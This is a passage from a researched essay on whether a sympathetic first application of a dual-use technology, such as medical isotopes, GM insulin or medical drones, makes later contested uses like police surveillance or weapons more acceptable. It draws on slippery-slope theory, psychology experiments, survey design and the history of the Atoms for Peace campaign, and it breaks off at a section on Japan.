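# Do sympathetic first applications shape later acceptance of dual-use technologies?

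## The question, the terms and the evidence that could answer it

A dual-use technology has a core capability that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Such technologies often reach the public through a use that few people oppose, and more contested uses follow. For example, the British telecoms company BT installed a filter called Cleanfeed to block child pornography. BT later used it to block Newzbin2, a site that film studios had taken to court over copyright. According to Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep As EU Police May Gain Access To Asylum Seekers* (2012), BT could block Newzbin2 because the filter was already in place.

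That explanation concerns equipment, and it could be true even if no BT customer had grown fonder of web blocking. A common suspicion about dual-use technologies is the stronger claim that people get used to a technology through its most sympathetic use, and then tolerate uses they would have resisted if those had come first.

The claim is causal: the sympathetic first use produced more acceptance of the later, contested use than there would otherwise have been. Comparing what happened with a world where the sympathetic use never arrived but the contested one still did tests whether the sympathetic use mattered at all. Comparing it with a world where the two uses came in the opposite order tests whether coming first mattered. The claim is also about probability. Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glen Whitman argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that one step down a slippery slope makes the next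 more likely, but not inevitable. So one refusal of a later use does not refute the claim, nor does one expansion establish it.

### The terms

A sympathetic first application is an early, prominent use whose beneficiaries attract wide sympathy, such as patients or lost children. It need not be the earliest use. Nuclear fission, for example, was used to destroy two cities before its products reached many hospitals. Spillover is a change in people's approval of one use caused by their exposure to another, and it can be negative. Deployment sequencing means choosing the order in which a technology's uses are introduced, for any reason. A company might start with the safest use out of caution, or with the most sympathetic one to win people over.

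Function creep is the spread of a system from its original purpose to other purposes, often without a new decision. The sociologist Gary Marx was writing about "surveillance creep" in the 1980s. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) cites his 1988 book on undercover policing for the idea of small changes in surveillance that are hard to notice and can do harm. Marx's later encyclopedia article, *Surveillance Studies* (2015), treats creep as one possible stage in the "career" of a surveillance tool. A tool may creep or "gallop" towards new goals and users. Laws or policies may also restrict a tactic that began without rules, which Marx calls "surveillance constriction". One of his examples is the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which followed new worries about DNA.

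In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. Each step looks like more of the same, but the system ends up doing something different in kind. Koops argues that people who call a change "creep" are also asserting that apparently steady growth hid a change in kind, and demanding a debate about it. Because his definition is about data-processing systems, it suits a police database better than a medical isotope. The broader sense given above covers both.

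An essay published by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objects that definitions like this one treat creep as an exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that people should expect repurposing. If that is right, the first use explains less of what follows, because these systems would spread even if their original purpose were less sympathetic than finding a lost child.

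### Tolerance, permission and practice

"Acceptance" has three meanings that need to be kept separate. Public tolerance is what people say they accept, or do not act against. Regulatory permission is what laws, licences, waivers or official guidance allow. Practice is what operators do.

Bøge and Lauritsen's history of the Danish police DNA database shows how much a technology's later use can differ from the use it was approved for. Parliament set up the database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate. That autumn the police on the island of Bornholm, facing a run of burglaries, spotted a loophole. They could not register an identified burglar, but they could register unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique had also made it possible to get a profile from saliva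 on the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars tended to leave behind. Early in 2001 one suspect's profile matched four stored traces, and he eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered everything else in the database combined, and in 2005 parliament widened the law so that police could register burglars too.

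The practice therefore began more than four years before it was permitted. Bøge and Lauritsen report no polling, so public tolerance may have risen, fallen or stayed the same during that time. Permission can also come before practice. In 2008 the EU adopted rules to link its members' police DNA databases by August 2011, but some countries had no database, the profiles matched only partly across borders, and much of the software could not exchange data. Five years after the deadline, the network was still only partly working.

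### How one decision makes another likelier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) described how one decision can lead to another. He defined a slippery slope broadly, as any case where decision A, which a person may like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Under this definition, a slippery slope can exist even when someone can draw a sensible line between A and B, because other voters, judges and legislators may not draw it there.

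Volokh's running example is gun registration leading to confiscation. Registration might teach people to see gun ownership as a privilege. It might seem too small a change to bother about, give gun-control groups political momentum, or deter new buyers until owners are too few to resist. The government would also know which houses to search, and police might have legal grounds for a search warrant. Volokh found only the last two routes fairly plausible in this case, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about guns. He added that registration could also make confiscation less likely, by energising gun-rights groups or, if it seemed useless, by putting off people who had supported it.

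Volokh wrote about legislatures and courts, and suggested only in passing that his analysis might extend to administrative agencies. Applied to technologies, it yields four pathways from a first application to later acceptance: changed attitudes, legal precedent and the beneficiaries who defend it, existing systems that make the next use cheap, and an operating record that regulators rely on.

Attitudes can change because people short of time treat the law as evidence of what is right, which Volokh calls the "is-ought heuristic". He cites a survey in which support for race preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them. He conjectures that the effect is stronger where people lack firm views, trust the institution and think the subject calls for experts, as is the case with many new technologies. Familiarity alone might have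 a similar effect. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, points out that facial recognition, once found in dystopian fiction, now unlocks phones and gets people onto flights. These examples show how common the technology has become, but not whether people who unlock a phone with their face mind police cameras any less.

A precedent can help justify later uses even if public opinion does not change. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi described a Swedish example in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1973 law allowed preventive surveillance, including phone tapping, of suspected members of foreign terrorist organisations whom the state wanted to deport but could not. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. In 2007 the government gained much wider powers of preventive surveillance and cited the older rules to argue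 that the new powers were not unprecedented. Naarttijärvi thinks this took some skilful cherry-picking, but even a weak precedent can be useful. People who benefit from a first application can then press for more. In Volokh's example, parents who receive a $4,000 school voucher become a constituency for a bigger one. Patients, hospitals and manufacturers could similarly press for wider use of a medical technology.

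Volokh gives a worked example for built systems. The police propose street cameras and promise to recycle the tapes every day. A fifth of voters want no cameras, another fifth want cameras only on those terms, and the remaining 60% would also welcome face recognition and a permanent archive. Suppose that 30% of each pro-camera group object to the cost of any system. The modest plan passes with 56% of the vote (14% plus 42%), whereas the full plan would have failed at the outset with 42%. Once the cameras are up and the money is spent, the full plan passes with 60%, although nobody has changed their opinion of surveillance.

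The numbers are invented, but the pattern has real parallels. San Diego police began using video from streetlight "environmental sensors" soon after the sensors were installed and wrote their own policies for doing so, according to a commentary in Voice of San Diego. The EU's Eurodac database of asylum seekers' fingerprints began as a way to decide which country should handle an asylum application. A 2013 regulation let law-enforcement authorities request comparisons against it, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

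An operating record lowers a different barrier, the risk that a new scheme will be run badly. A small pilot that works reassures people who liked the idea but doubted the execution, while one that fails makes them warier. For a regulator, flight hours or patient follow-up could serve the same purpose. Such records can mislead, though. Volokh warns that people may credit a policy with improvements it did not cause, that benefits are often quicker to see than burdens, and that a policy's backers often help evaluate it. He also notes that identifiable people may feel the benefits deeply while the burdens fall on people who do not know they are bearing them. Sympathetic first applications seem especially prone to this because their appeal comes from identifiable, grateful beneficiaries.

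Many of these pathways don't depend on sympathy. Cameras bought to count traffic lower the cost of face recognition as much as cameras bought to find lost children, and a good safety record can reassure a regulator even if the first use was not sympathetic. Sympathy most directly affects attitudes and lobbying, because it is harder to refuse a sick child's parents than a vendor. On the other pathways, it may matter only at the start, by getting the first use approved and paid for. In that case, concern for lost children leads to the cameras being installed, and later uses follow because the installed cameras make face recognition cheaper.

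### Why the order of events proves little

Volokh wanted to include case histories of law moving from A to B but decided against it. It is generally very hard to tell whether A caused B or whether B would have happened without A, and he feared that the histories would prove "more controversial than persuasive". The same counterfactual is missing for every technology that went from a sympathetic use to a harsher one.

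The remembered cases are also a biased sample. Writers use the word "creep" after a system has spread, so a collection of creep stories contains hardly any systems that stayed where they were. Volokh suggested studying apparent slippery slopes on which nobody slipped, and Marx's term "constriction" describes tools whose use shrank. How a case is classified also depends on when the observer stops counting. In the late 1980s, after the murder of the prime minister Olof Palme, a Swedish parliamentary committee considered extending the 1973 surveillance powers and rejected further exceptions as "out of the question". A historian writing in 1990 would have classified the law as a limit that held, while one writing in 2008 would have classified it as a slippery slope.

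September 11 and the bombings in Madrid and London came between those dates, and Naarttijärvi attributes the change to them. The old law made the new one easier to defend, but it had been available for decades without producing that change. Common causes of this kind occur throughout the history of technology, and falling cost is probably the most frequent. The DNA technique that let Danish police profile a cigarette butt would have made burglary an attractive target whatever crimes parliament had listed in 2000. When a technology gets cheaper, the uses people value most tend to come first and the less valued ones later. This can produce an order that looks suspicious even if the early uses persuaded no one to accept the later ones.

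### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A randomised survey directly estimates what people would think of the contested use if they had not seen the sympathetic one. Researchers show the sympathetic use to one randomly chosen group and something neutral to another, then ask both about the contested use. Apart from chance, the difference between the groups' answers is the spillover. However, such a survey measures reactions to a description within minutes, and does not measure the effects of precedent or installed equipment.

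Polls taken before and after a technology is actually introduced are more realistic, but they need a control. Suppose approval of police drones rises from 40% to 50% in a region that gets medical drones, and from 40% to 47% in a similar region that does not. The estimated effect of the medical drones is the three-point difference between those increases, assuming approval would otherwise have changed equally in both regions. The wording of the question also matters. In Volokh's camera example, a poll that asked only whether to adopt the full system would show support rising from 42% to 60%. A careless reader would conclude that attitudes had softened, when only the price had changed.

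Internal documents, unlike polls, can reveal why someone chose to take steps in a particular order. Occasionally the plan is public. In 1976 Pete Shields, founder of the group that became Handgun Control, Inc., told the *New Yorker* that the campaign would have to go "one step at a time", from slowing handgun production to registration to a near-total ban on possession. The United States has never enacted such a ban nationally, so evidence that people planned a sequence does not show that it worked.

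Technologies whose first use was unsympathetic provide a different check. If their later uses were accepted about as easily, a sympathetic first use was not necessary for that acceptance. No such comparison can fully isolate the effect of the first use, because technologies also differ in danger, price and visibility. The cases below allow different comparisons, which don't all have the same weaknesses.

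| Technology | First use | Later use | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Medical isotopes, promoted after the bomb as part of the peaceful atom | Nuclear power | Opinion on medicine against opinion on power; the campaign's own papers |
| Gene therapy | Somatic editing: changing genes in one patient's body cells | Germline editing: changes that children can inherit | Rules and opinion for the two uses, side by side |
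| Facial recognition | Finding missing children, as with the Delhi police system | General policing | Purpose stated at purchase against recorded use |
| Drones | War, with medical delivery arriving later | Policing | A technology with an unsympathetic start |
| Genetically modified food | Crops altered mainly to suit growers | A wider range of modified foods | A start without a sympathetic beneficiary, against the same methods in medicine |

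## Whether approval of one use carries over to another

Of the four pathways from a first application to later acceptance, changed attitudes are the easiest to study by experiment, because a researcher can randomly assign who hears about the sympathetic use. Two long-established findings in psychology, one about how people feel about a technology and one about what they have already agreed to, also make spillover seem likely. But neither finding involves a second, more contested use, so inferring spillover from them requires further assumptions.

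### Feelings about a technology

People who like a technology tend to think it is safer. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use their overall good or bad feeling about a technology ("affect") as a shortcut when they judge its risks and benefits. People usually see riskier technologies as less beneficial, although actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies rarely tolerate dangerous activities that bring little benefit.

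In the first of two experiments, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Some could take as long as they liked, and others had about five seconds per rating. The correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.12 across participants without time pressure and −0.37 across those with it, which fits the idea that hurried people rely more on feelings.

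The second experiment is closer to the question of spillover. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and then rated them again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. Among its readers, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual answers were less consistent than these averages suggest. The rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in 34% of all trials, and in 45% of those where the text had changed the rating it did address as intended.

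Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. A sympathetic first application is in effect a message about high benefits, and such messages lowered judged risk by 0.62 points in the replication. Messages about high risks lowered judged benefit by more, 1.01 points. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment showed that feelings caused these effects. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

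Suppose a story about drones carrying blood to rural hospitals lowers the risk people see in drones by 0.6 points. This would increase support for police drones only if people judge police drones by their feeling about drones in general, and if risk is what bothers them. Learning that drones rarely crash will not reassure someone who objects to being watched. The time-pressure result also suggests that any carry-over would be strongest when people answer quickly, as they do in a telephone poll.

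### From a small request to a large one

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described what they called the foot-in-the-door effect. In their best-known experiment, they asked Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, roughly three-quarters of these householders agreed to have a large, ugly billboard on the same subject in their front garden, compared with fewer than one in five of those who had not received the first request.

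*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that no later study has found an effect as large as the original experiment did. The project repeated the experiment in two countries, and in 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between getting the first request and agreeing to the second was .17 (roughly 0.35 standard deviations). In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations across 37 estimates. Most of those estimates came from small experiments, with a median of 74 participants, and they could not rule out that unpublished failures had inflated the average.

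Even 0.35 would be a big shift if it applied to technologies, but there are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, the 1984 analysis found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, and the estimates in the newer one all come from requests to help, volunteer or donate. Allowing police to scan faces at a demonstration is not obviously a favour of that kind. Second, participants had received a personal request and usually agreed to it, whereas most people who hear about a new gene therapy have not agreed to anything. Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect of about 0.03 in experiments outside the foot-in-the-door tradition, where participants typically imagined, recalled or performed a good deed and then had a chance to do another.

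The pathway might still apply to people who have actively taken part, such as by voting for a pilot scheme or enrolling their child in a database. But starting with a small request has less of an advantage over starting with a large one than the foot-in-the-door effect alone would suggest. The 1984 analysis found a nearly equal correlation, .15, for the opposite technique, in which people refuse a large request and then receive a smaller one. A sponsor who wanted only a modest use could therefore benefit from proposing an extreme use first, provided the modest proposal followed quickly.

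### How much the purpose matters

If people judged technologies mainly by an overall feeling, they would support different uses of the same machine to a fairly similar degree. In *A Drone by Any Other Name*, PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tested how much support varies for civilian drones. They recruited 576 Americans in late 2014 and another 301 in late 2015 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read a short scenario in which an organisation was exploring possible uses of drones, then rated their approval and support on a 7-point scale.

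The researchers randomly varied five features of the scenario. The organisation was the US government or a private company, and its purpose was environmental (taking water samples), economic (making jobs such as package delivery more efficient) or security (looking out for illegal activity). The aircraft had one of four names and one of three levels of autonomy. The text presented the project as either promoting something good or preventing something bad. These features combine to make 144 possible scenarios.

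Purpose had by far the largest effect of the five. With participants' attitudes held constant, support was 1.15 points lower for security than for environmental purposes, and 0.58 points lower for economic ones. Without those controls, the gap between security and environmental purposes was 1.36 points. This is probably the better estimate of the total effect, because participants rated the organisation's trustworthiness after reading the scenario, and holding trust constant removes any part of the effect that comes from lower trust in the organisation. The choice between government and company changed support by about a quarter of a point, as did the choice between promotion and prevention. Autonomy made little difference.

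Support was also about the same whether participants read about "drones", "aerial robots" or "unmanned aerial vehicles". Some in the industry had wanted journalists to stop writing "drone" because they feared it called military strikes to mind. The result is weak evidence against spillover from a harsh early use to milder later ones, because people may translate the unfamiliar terms into "drone" as they read, as PytlikZillig and colleagues suggest.

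Opinion also changed little between the two samples. In both years, 39% of those who read a security scenario were on the supportive side of the scale, while for environmental scenarios the figure was 68% in 2014 and 71% in 2015. The samples are too small to establish that another year of civilian drones did not raise support for security uses. Only about 100 people would have read a security scenario in 2015, so the change from the year before has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. The study also had no unexposed comparison group, and participants recruited this way do not represent the country.

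The experiment shows that a drone's purpose affects how acceptable people find it. It does not test spillover, because each participant saw only one use. The 1.36-point gap could have arisen without any spillover, or water-sampling drones could have narrowed it by making police drones slightly more acceptable.

Surveys on genetics show a similar dependence on purpose. *What do people think about genetic engineering?* reviewed 53 publications from 35 years of research on the modification of humans and animals, and found a clear ranking of applications that did not change substantially over time. If approval of the favoured medical uses had been steadily leaking into the others, the differences should have narrowed. (A rise or fall common to every use would have left the ranking alone, so the stability does not exclude that.)

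However, people don't necessarily divide up uses the way regulators do. In *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing*, based on 3,587 respondents, opinions on therapy and on enhancement formed two separate clusters. Many laws treat editing embryos very differently from editing the cells of living patients, but opinions on the two fell into the same cluster when the aim was to treat disease. People who favoured one tended to favour the other, though not necessarily to the same degree. This suggests that acceptance may carry over more easily between uses with the same purpose than between uses of the same technique. If so, a medical first use would raise acceptance of later medical uses more than acceptance of uses in policing.

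### Insulin, soybeans and rice

Genetic engineering offers a rough historical test because its first important product was a medicine. In 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. Until then, people with diabetes had injected insulin from pigs and cattle. They were a very sympathetic group of beneficiaries, and the new product met little public resistance.

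The first mass use of genetic engineering in food came in 1996, when American farmers began planting soybeans that tolerate a weedkiller. The plants made weeding simpler for growers and were profitable for the company that sold both the seed and the weedkiller, but they gave shoppers no noticeable benefit. They met fierce opposition in Europe, even though patients had by then been injecting engineered insulin for fourteen years. The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys recorded falling support for modified food in the late 1990s, while medical uses remained popular. In the 2010 survey, opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, whereas nearly two-thirds of respondents approved of gene therapy, many of them only if it was strictly regulated.

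The same split can exist within one group of people who know some biology. In *Medical student acceptance on gene therapy to increase children's well-being*, a survey in Indonesia, 79% of students agreed with gene therapy for fatal diseases, but only 27% agreed with genetically modified food technology, and most were neutral about it. Medical students are not typical of the public, and they probably favor treatments. But if strong approval of a medical use automatically made people more favorable to the underlying technique, the effect should have been visible in this group.

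Approval of genetically engineered insulin did not carry over to engineered soybeans. This counts against the broad claim that a sympathetic use improves the reputation of everything made by the same method. It counts less against the narrower claim that approval carries over only between uses people connect, because many shoppers probably never thought of insulin and soybeans as the same technology.

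The narrower version underlies a popular claim that people would have accepted genetically modified food if the first products had benefited those who ate them. The claim has some logic, because shoppers who see no benefit in a product have reason to avoid it if they suspect even a tiny risk. The affect heuristic also predicts that a visible benefit would have made the risk seem smaller.

Modified foods with a consumer benefit came first, in small quantities. The Flavr Savr tomato, which Calgene had engineered to soften more slowly, went on sale in the United States in 1994. In Britain, two supermarket chains began selling purée from modified tomatoes in early 1996, before the modified soybeans arrived. The purée was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. The soybeans then arrived mixed with conventional ones, as an ingredient in processed food, and public opinion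 turned against modified food. By 1999 the supermarkets had withdrawn the purée.

The British purée won over shoppers, roughly as the claim predicts, but their approval did not prevent opposition to the soybeans, and the row over modified food eventually ended sales of the purée as well. If there was any spillover, it was from the contested soybeans to the popular purée.

This is only one product in one country, and 1996 was an unusually bad year to introduce a novel food in Britain. In March the government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. The outcome might have been different if several useful modified foods had been on sale over a longer period. The evidence that a product's benefits help sell that product is stronger than the evidence that they would have led people to accept modified food in general.

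Golden Rice is often cited in this argument, but it arrived after the dispute over modified soybeans had begun. Its inventors, who announced it in 2000, engineered it to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries, so the rice had beneficiaries as sympathetic as any patient. Opponents still called it a Trojan horse for other modified crops, and in 2013 protesters in the Philippines destroyed a field trial. The Philippine government approved commercial growing in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024. The case shows that a sympathetic use can fail to win acceptance once a technology is already controversial, but not what would have happened if the rice had come before the soybeans.

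Opponents who already suspect a plan to win them over may treat an appealing use as evidence of that plan and become more hostile. This complicates matters for any sponsor who hopes that sympathy for one use will spread to others.

In the United States, modified soybeans came to cover more than nine-tenths of soybean acreage without any sympathetic beneficiary. Farmers decided whether to buy the seed, and they liked it. Shoppers mostly ate the resulting food without labels identifying it as modified. Regulatory approval and use of a technology can evidently spread widely without anyone having to persuade the public.

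### Experiments on carry-over

Several experiments measure whether a judgement of one thing spreads to another, but none of those described below had participants see a benign use of a technology and then rate a contested use of the same technology.

The clearest result is that disagreeing with a speaker on one issue can make people less receptive to that speaker's argument on another. In *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), Americans read an argument for joining the CPTPP, a trade pact among countries mostly around the Pacific. For some of them, the same speaker also took a pro-life position on abortion. Among 1,118 pro-choice respondents, this reduced support for the pact by 11 percentage points. When participants read the same two passages but believed they came from different speakers, the difference was less than one point. Reading the abortion passage without the trade argument also had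 no meaningful effect on support for the pact. Among the 374 pro-life respondents, support rose by 6 points when the speaker shared their view, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

People apparently carried over a judgement about the speaker, even to a subject unrelated to abortion. If technologies work in a similar way, a hospital that flies blood samples by drone earns goodwill for itself but little for the police. More goodwill might carry over if one company supplied both medical and police drone services under the same name. In the drone survey, participants who rated the organisation one standard deviation more trustworthy supported its plans by about half a point more, which fits this explanation. But that is only a correlation, and people may also call an organisation trustworthy because they like its plans.

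A bad experience with one AI seems to affect how people judge others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on government work such as allocating benefits and law enforcement. Participants generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human's. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) examined moral judgements, including whether people's judgements of one chatbot, or one human personal assistant, affect their judgements of chatbots or assistants in general. It concluded that people judge all AIs by the actions of one, and suggested that this may be because they see AIs as a uniform group.

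These studies don't show that a successful application affects attitudes to later ones as much as a failed one does. The replication of the affect heuristic gives some reason to doubt it, since bad news about risk had more effect than good news about benefits. If that asymmetry holds more generally, a first application may help later ones most by avoiding a scandal, which a use that stirs little emotion could do equally well.

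A field experiment found no detectable carry-over from saving water to saving electricity. Goette and Lim (2025), in *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, gave some of more than 2,000 residents real-time feedback and comparisons with others. Two programmes aimed at showers significantly reduced shower use, but air-conditioning use stayed the same, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude anything but a small effect. The reverse test is less informative because the programme aimed at air conditioning did not change air-conditioning use. The study measured habits rather than approval, but saving water and saving electricity look at least as closely related as medical and police drones.

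### A direct test

The missing experiment is a randomised survey of the kind outlined earlier. Suppose one group reads about drones that carry blood to rural clinics and the other reads a neutral text of the same length. If support for police drones that watch crowds then averaged 3.75 on a 7-point scale in the first group and 3.50 in the second, the spillover would be 0.25 points. The standard deviation of support in the survey by PytlikZillig and colleagues was about 1.7 points, judging from the published standard errors, so the spillover would be about 0.15 standard deviations.

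The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a shift of 0.15 this gives 697, or about 700 people per arm. Halving the shift quadruples the number.

| Shift to detect (standard deviations) | Approximate points on the 7-point scale | People per arm |
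|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 175 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 700 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 6,270 |

With 700 people per arm, a result of exactly zero would exclude shifts larger than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The test needs to be two-sided because the clinics might make crowd surveillance seem worse by comparison. The researchers should also check that the text made people like medical drones more, since a null result would mean little if it hadn't. In the Oregon experiment, the texts changed the rating they targeted only half the time, and support for a use that nearly everyone already favors has little room to rise.

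To find out whether coming first matters, two more groups could read about both uses in opposite orders and rate the police use at the end. Both groups would have the same information, so any difference in their ratings would come from the order.

A further variation would follow up the result about messengers by telling some people that one company runs both services and others that the operators are unrelated. This would be expensive, because researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in all, to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between the spillover with a shared operator and that with separate ones.

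Researchers could also ask participants to rate police drones several weeks after the reading, to test whether any effect lasts once the memory of a pleasant story has faded. If half the participants did not return, the basic two-arm test would initially need about 1,400 people per arm.

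## Nuclear medicine and the campaign for the peaceful atom

In the 1950s the US government tried to make people less afraid of atomic energy by publicising benign uses such as medicine, farming and electricity. The campaign is unusually well documented, because officials recorded their aims and polled some of the people they were trying to persuade. The medical uses were sympathetic, but they did not come first. Most people had learned of atomic energy from the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the campaign had to repair the technology's reputation.

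### Isotopes from a bomb reactor

A radioisotope is an unstable form of an element that gives off detectable radiation. Doctors can use them to irradiate tumours, and researchers can use them to follow a substance through the body. Before the Second World War, physicists made small quantities in particle accelerators called cyclotrons and shared them informally. The reactors of the wartime bomb project could make far more. In *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*, the historian Angela Creager (2009) describes how the US government turned one of these reactors, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, into a supplier for civilian hospitals and laboratories.

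Officials wanted the programme to show that atomic energy would have peacetime benefits, and they publicised it from the start. President Truman signed the necessary law on 1 August 1946. The next day the first shipment left from a stage in front of the reactor, while dozens of journalists took notes and photographs. It went to a cancer hospital in St Louis. By 1955 there had been nearly 64,000 shipments.

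Politicians and scientists talked of curing cancer with isotopes, and the early publicity drew on that hope before anyone had been able to test it. Isotopes proved less successful at treating cancer than expected, and more successful in diagnosis and research.

Medicine was among the first civilian uses of nuclear technology, but sympathy was probably not the main reason. Doctors and biologists had been working with isotopes since the 1930s, so they were ready customers. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the reactors in 1947, thought its lead in the field had been "forced upon it more or less by accident".

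Sympathy mattered more when the commission had to decide about exports. By March 1947, institutions in twenty foreign countries had asked to buy isotopes. None of these isotopes could directly help anyone build a bomb, though working with them would give foreign scientists useful experience. But exports would earn goodwill and might help the United States obtain uranium ore. The orders would also show which foreign scientists were busy with "no more mischievous work than radioisotope research". That summer the commissioners voted to allow exports, with one of the five, Lewis Strauss, dissenting.

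According to Creager, people thought of biology and medicine as civilian and of physics as military. The commission therefore gave medical treatment and biological research priority in the export programme, which it presented as humanitarian. Members of Congress still accused it in 1949 of endangering national security by sending isotopes to Norway and Finland. The few shipments to physical scientists caused particular alarm, so the programme's association with medicine apparently did little to make exports for physics more acceptable.

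The commission extended exports to industrial users in the early 1950s. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and Britain and Canada were selling isotopes with fewer restrictions, so refusing to export them would no longer have protected much. The extension therefore may not have resulted from a sympathetic first use.

### What officials hoped to change

At a meeting on 31 March 1953, President Eisenhower raised the possibility of using atomic weapons in the Korean War. According to the National Security Council's (1953) memorandum, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on using such weapons would have to end. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb for the time being, but he wanted to "make every effort now to dissipate this feeling".

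That exchange establishes the goal but does not mention medicine or electricity. The historian Peter Kuznick (2011) argues that Eisenhower decided to weaken the taboo by shifting attention to peaceful uses. Kuznick quotes Stefan Possony, a Defense Department consultant to the Psychological Strategy Board, who advised that people would accept the bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy also served "constructive ends".

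Here Possony clearly states the spillover hypothesis, which he hoped to use. However, the quotation comes from historians' accounts rather than his original advice, so it is hard to judge who read the advice or whether it influenced Eisenhower.

In December 1953 Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, in what became the Atoms for Peace programme. He said he wanted to "hasten the day when fear of the atom will begin to disappear". He also had reasons unrelated to the taboo. In *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, Michael Barletta (2001) notes that American officials expected nuclear technology to spread whatever they did, and hoped to slow and steer its spread by taking part.

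Possony's views in 1955 are easier to establish because he wrote a paper on Atoms for Peace that year for a panel advising Nelson Rockefeller, Eisenhower's special assistant. The paper survives with the panel's report, *Psychological Aspects of United States Strategy* (1955). Possony thought that relying on nuclear weapons weakened foreign support for the United States, and that Atoms for Peace had limited the damage by distracting people from the idea that Americans wanted a nuclear war. He added that the programme was starting to create a climate of opinion that would help other American projects, "including defense measures".

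Barletta quotes this paper as a secret report on foreign policy, but the panel's chairman wrote that individual members' papers were not part of the panel's report. The paper is good evidence of what one well-placed adviser believed, but weaker evidence of what the government had decided. Possony also offered no polling to support his claim that the psychological response had been good.

Most of the paper is about electricity. Possony expected nuclear power to cost about as much as power from coal, and he hoped that electrification abroad would create a huge market for American generators and appliances. Yet he conceded that, psychological pressures aside, there was "really no great urgency about nuclear power as such", because conventional fuels would be adequate for many years. This suggests that opinion was an important reason to hurry, at least for Possony.

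Other officials wanted weapons tests to get less attention, a more modest aim than making the bomb acceptable. The Operations Coordinating Board (OCB) coordinated how government agencies carried out national security policy. In January 1955, a draft of its *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) proposed releasing news about peaceful uses just before and after the tests.

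The draft included a calendar for 1955 with separate columns for political events, weapons events and peaceful events. For the first quarter, when reporters would be covering the first test of a new series in Nevada, the planners listed a possible announcement about building power reactors overseas and the opening of a reactor school near Chicago. For August they listed a proposed protest rally in Hiroshima on the 6th and an international conference on peaceful uses, due to open in Geneva on the 8th. The plans also included a special trip to the United States that spring for ten or twelve foreign doctors, as part of a programme of visits to cancer research hospitals.

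Someone who reads about cancer research instead of fallout may remain just as opposed to weapons tests. The Operations Coordinating Board could have succeeded without changing anyone's opinion, since a government that wants to keep testing may only need people to think about the tests less. Public tolerance includes what people do not act against, and on that definition distraction can increase it. A poll that asked directly about weapons tests would miss this effect because the question would draw people's attention back to them.

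### The Tokyo exhibition

Japan was one of the campaign's most difficult audiences. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and irradiated tuna went on sale in Japanese cities. Kuznick reports that by the following year 32 million people, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

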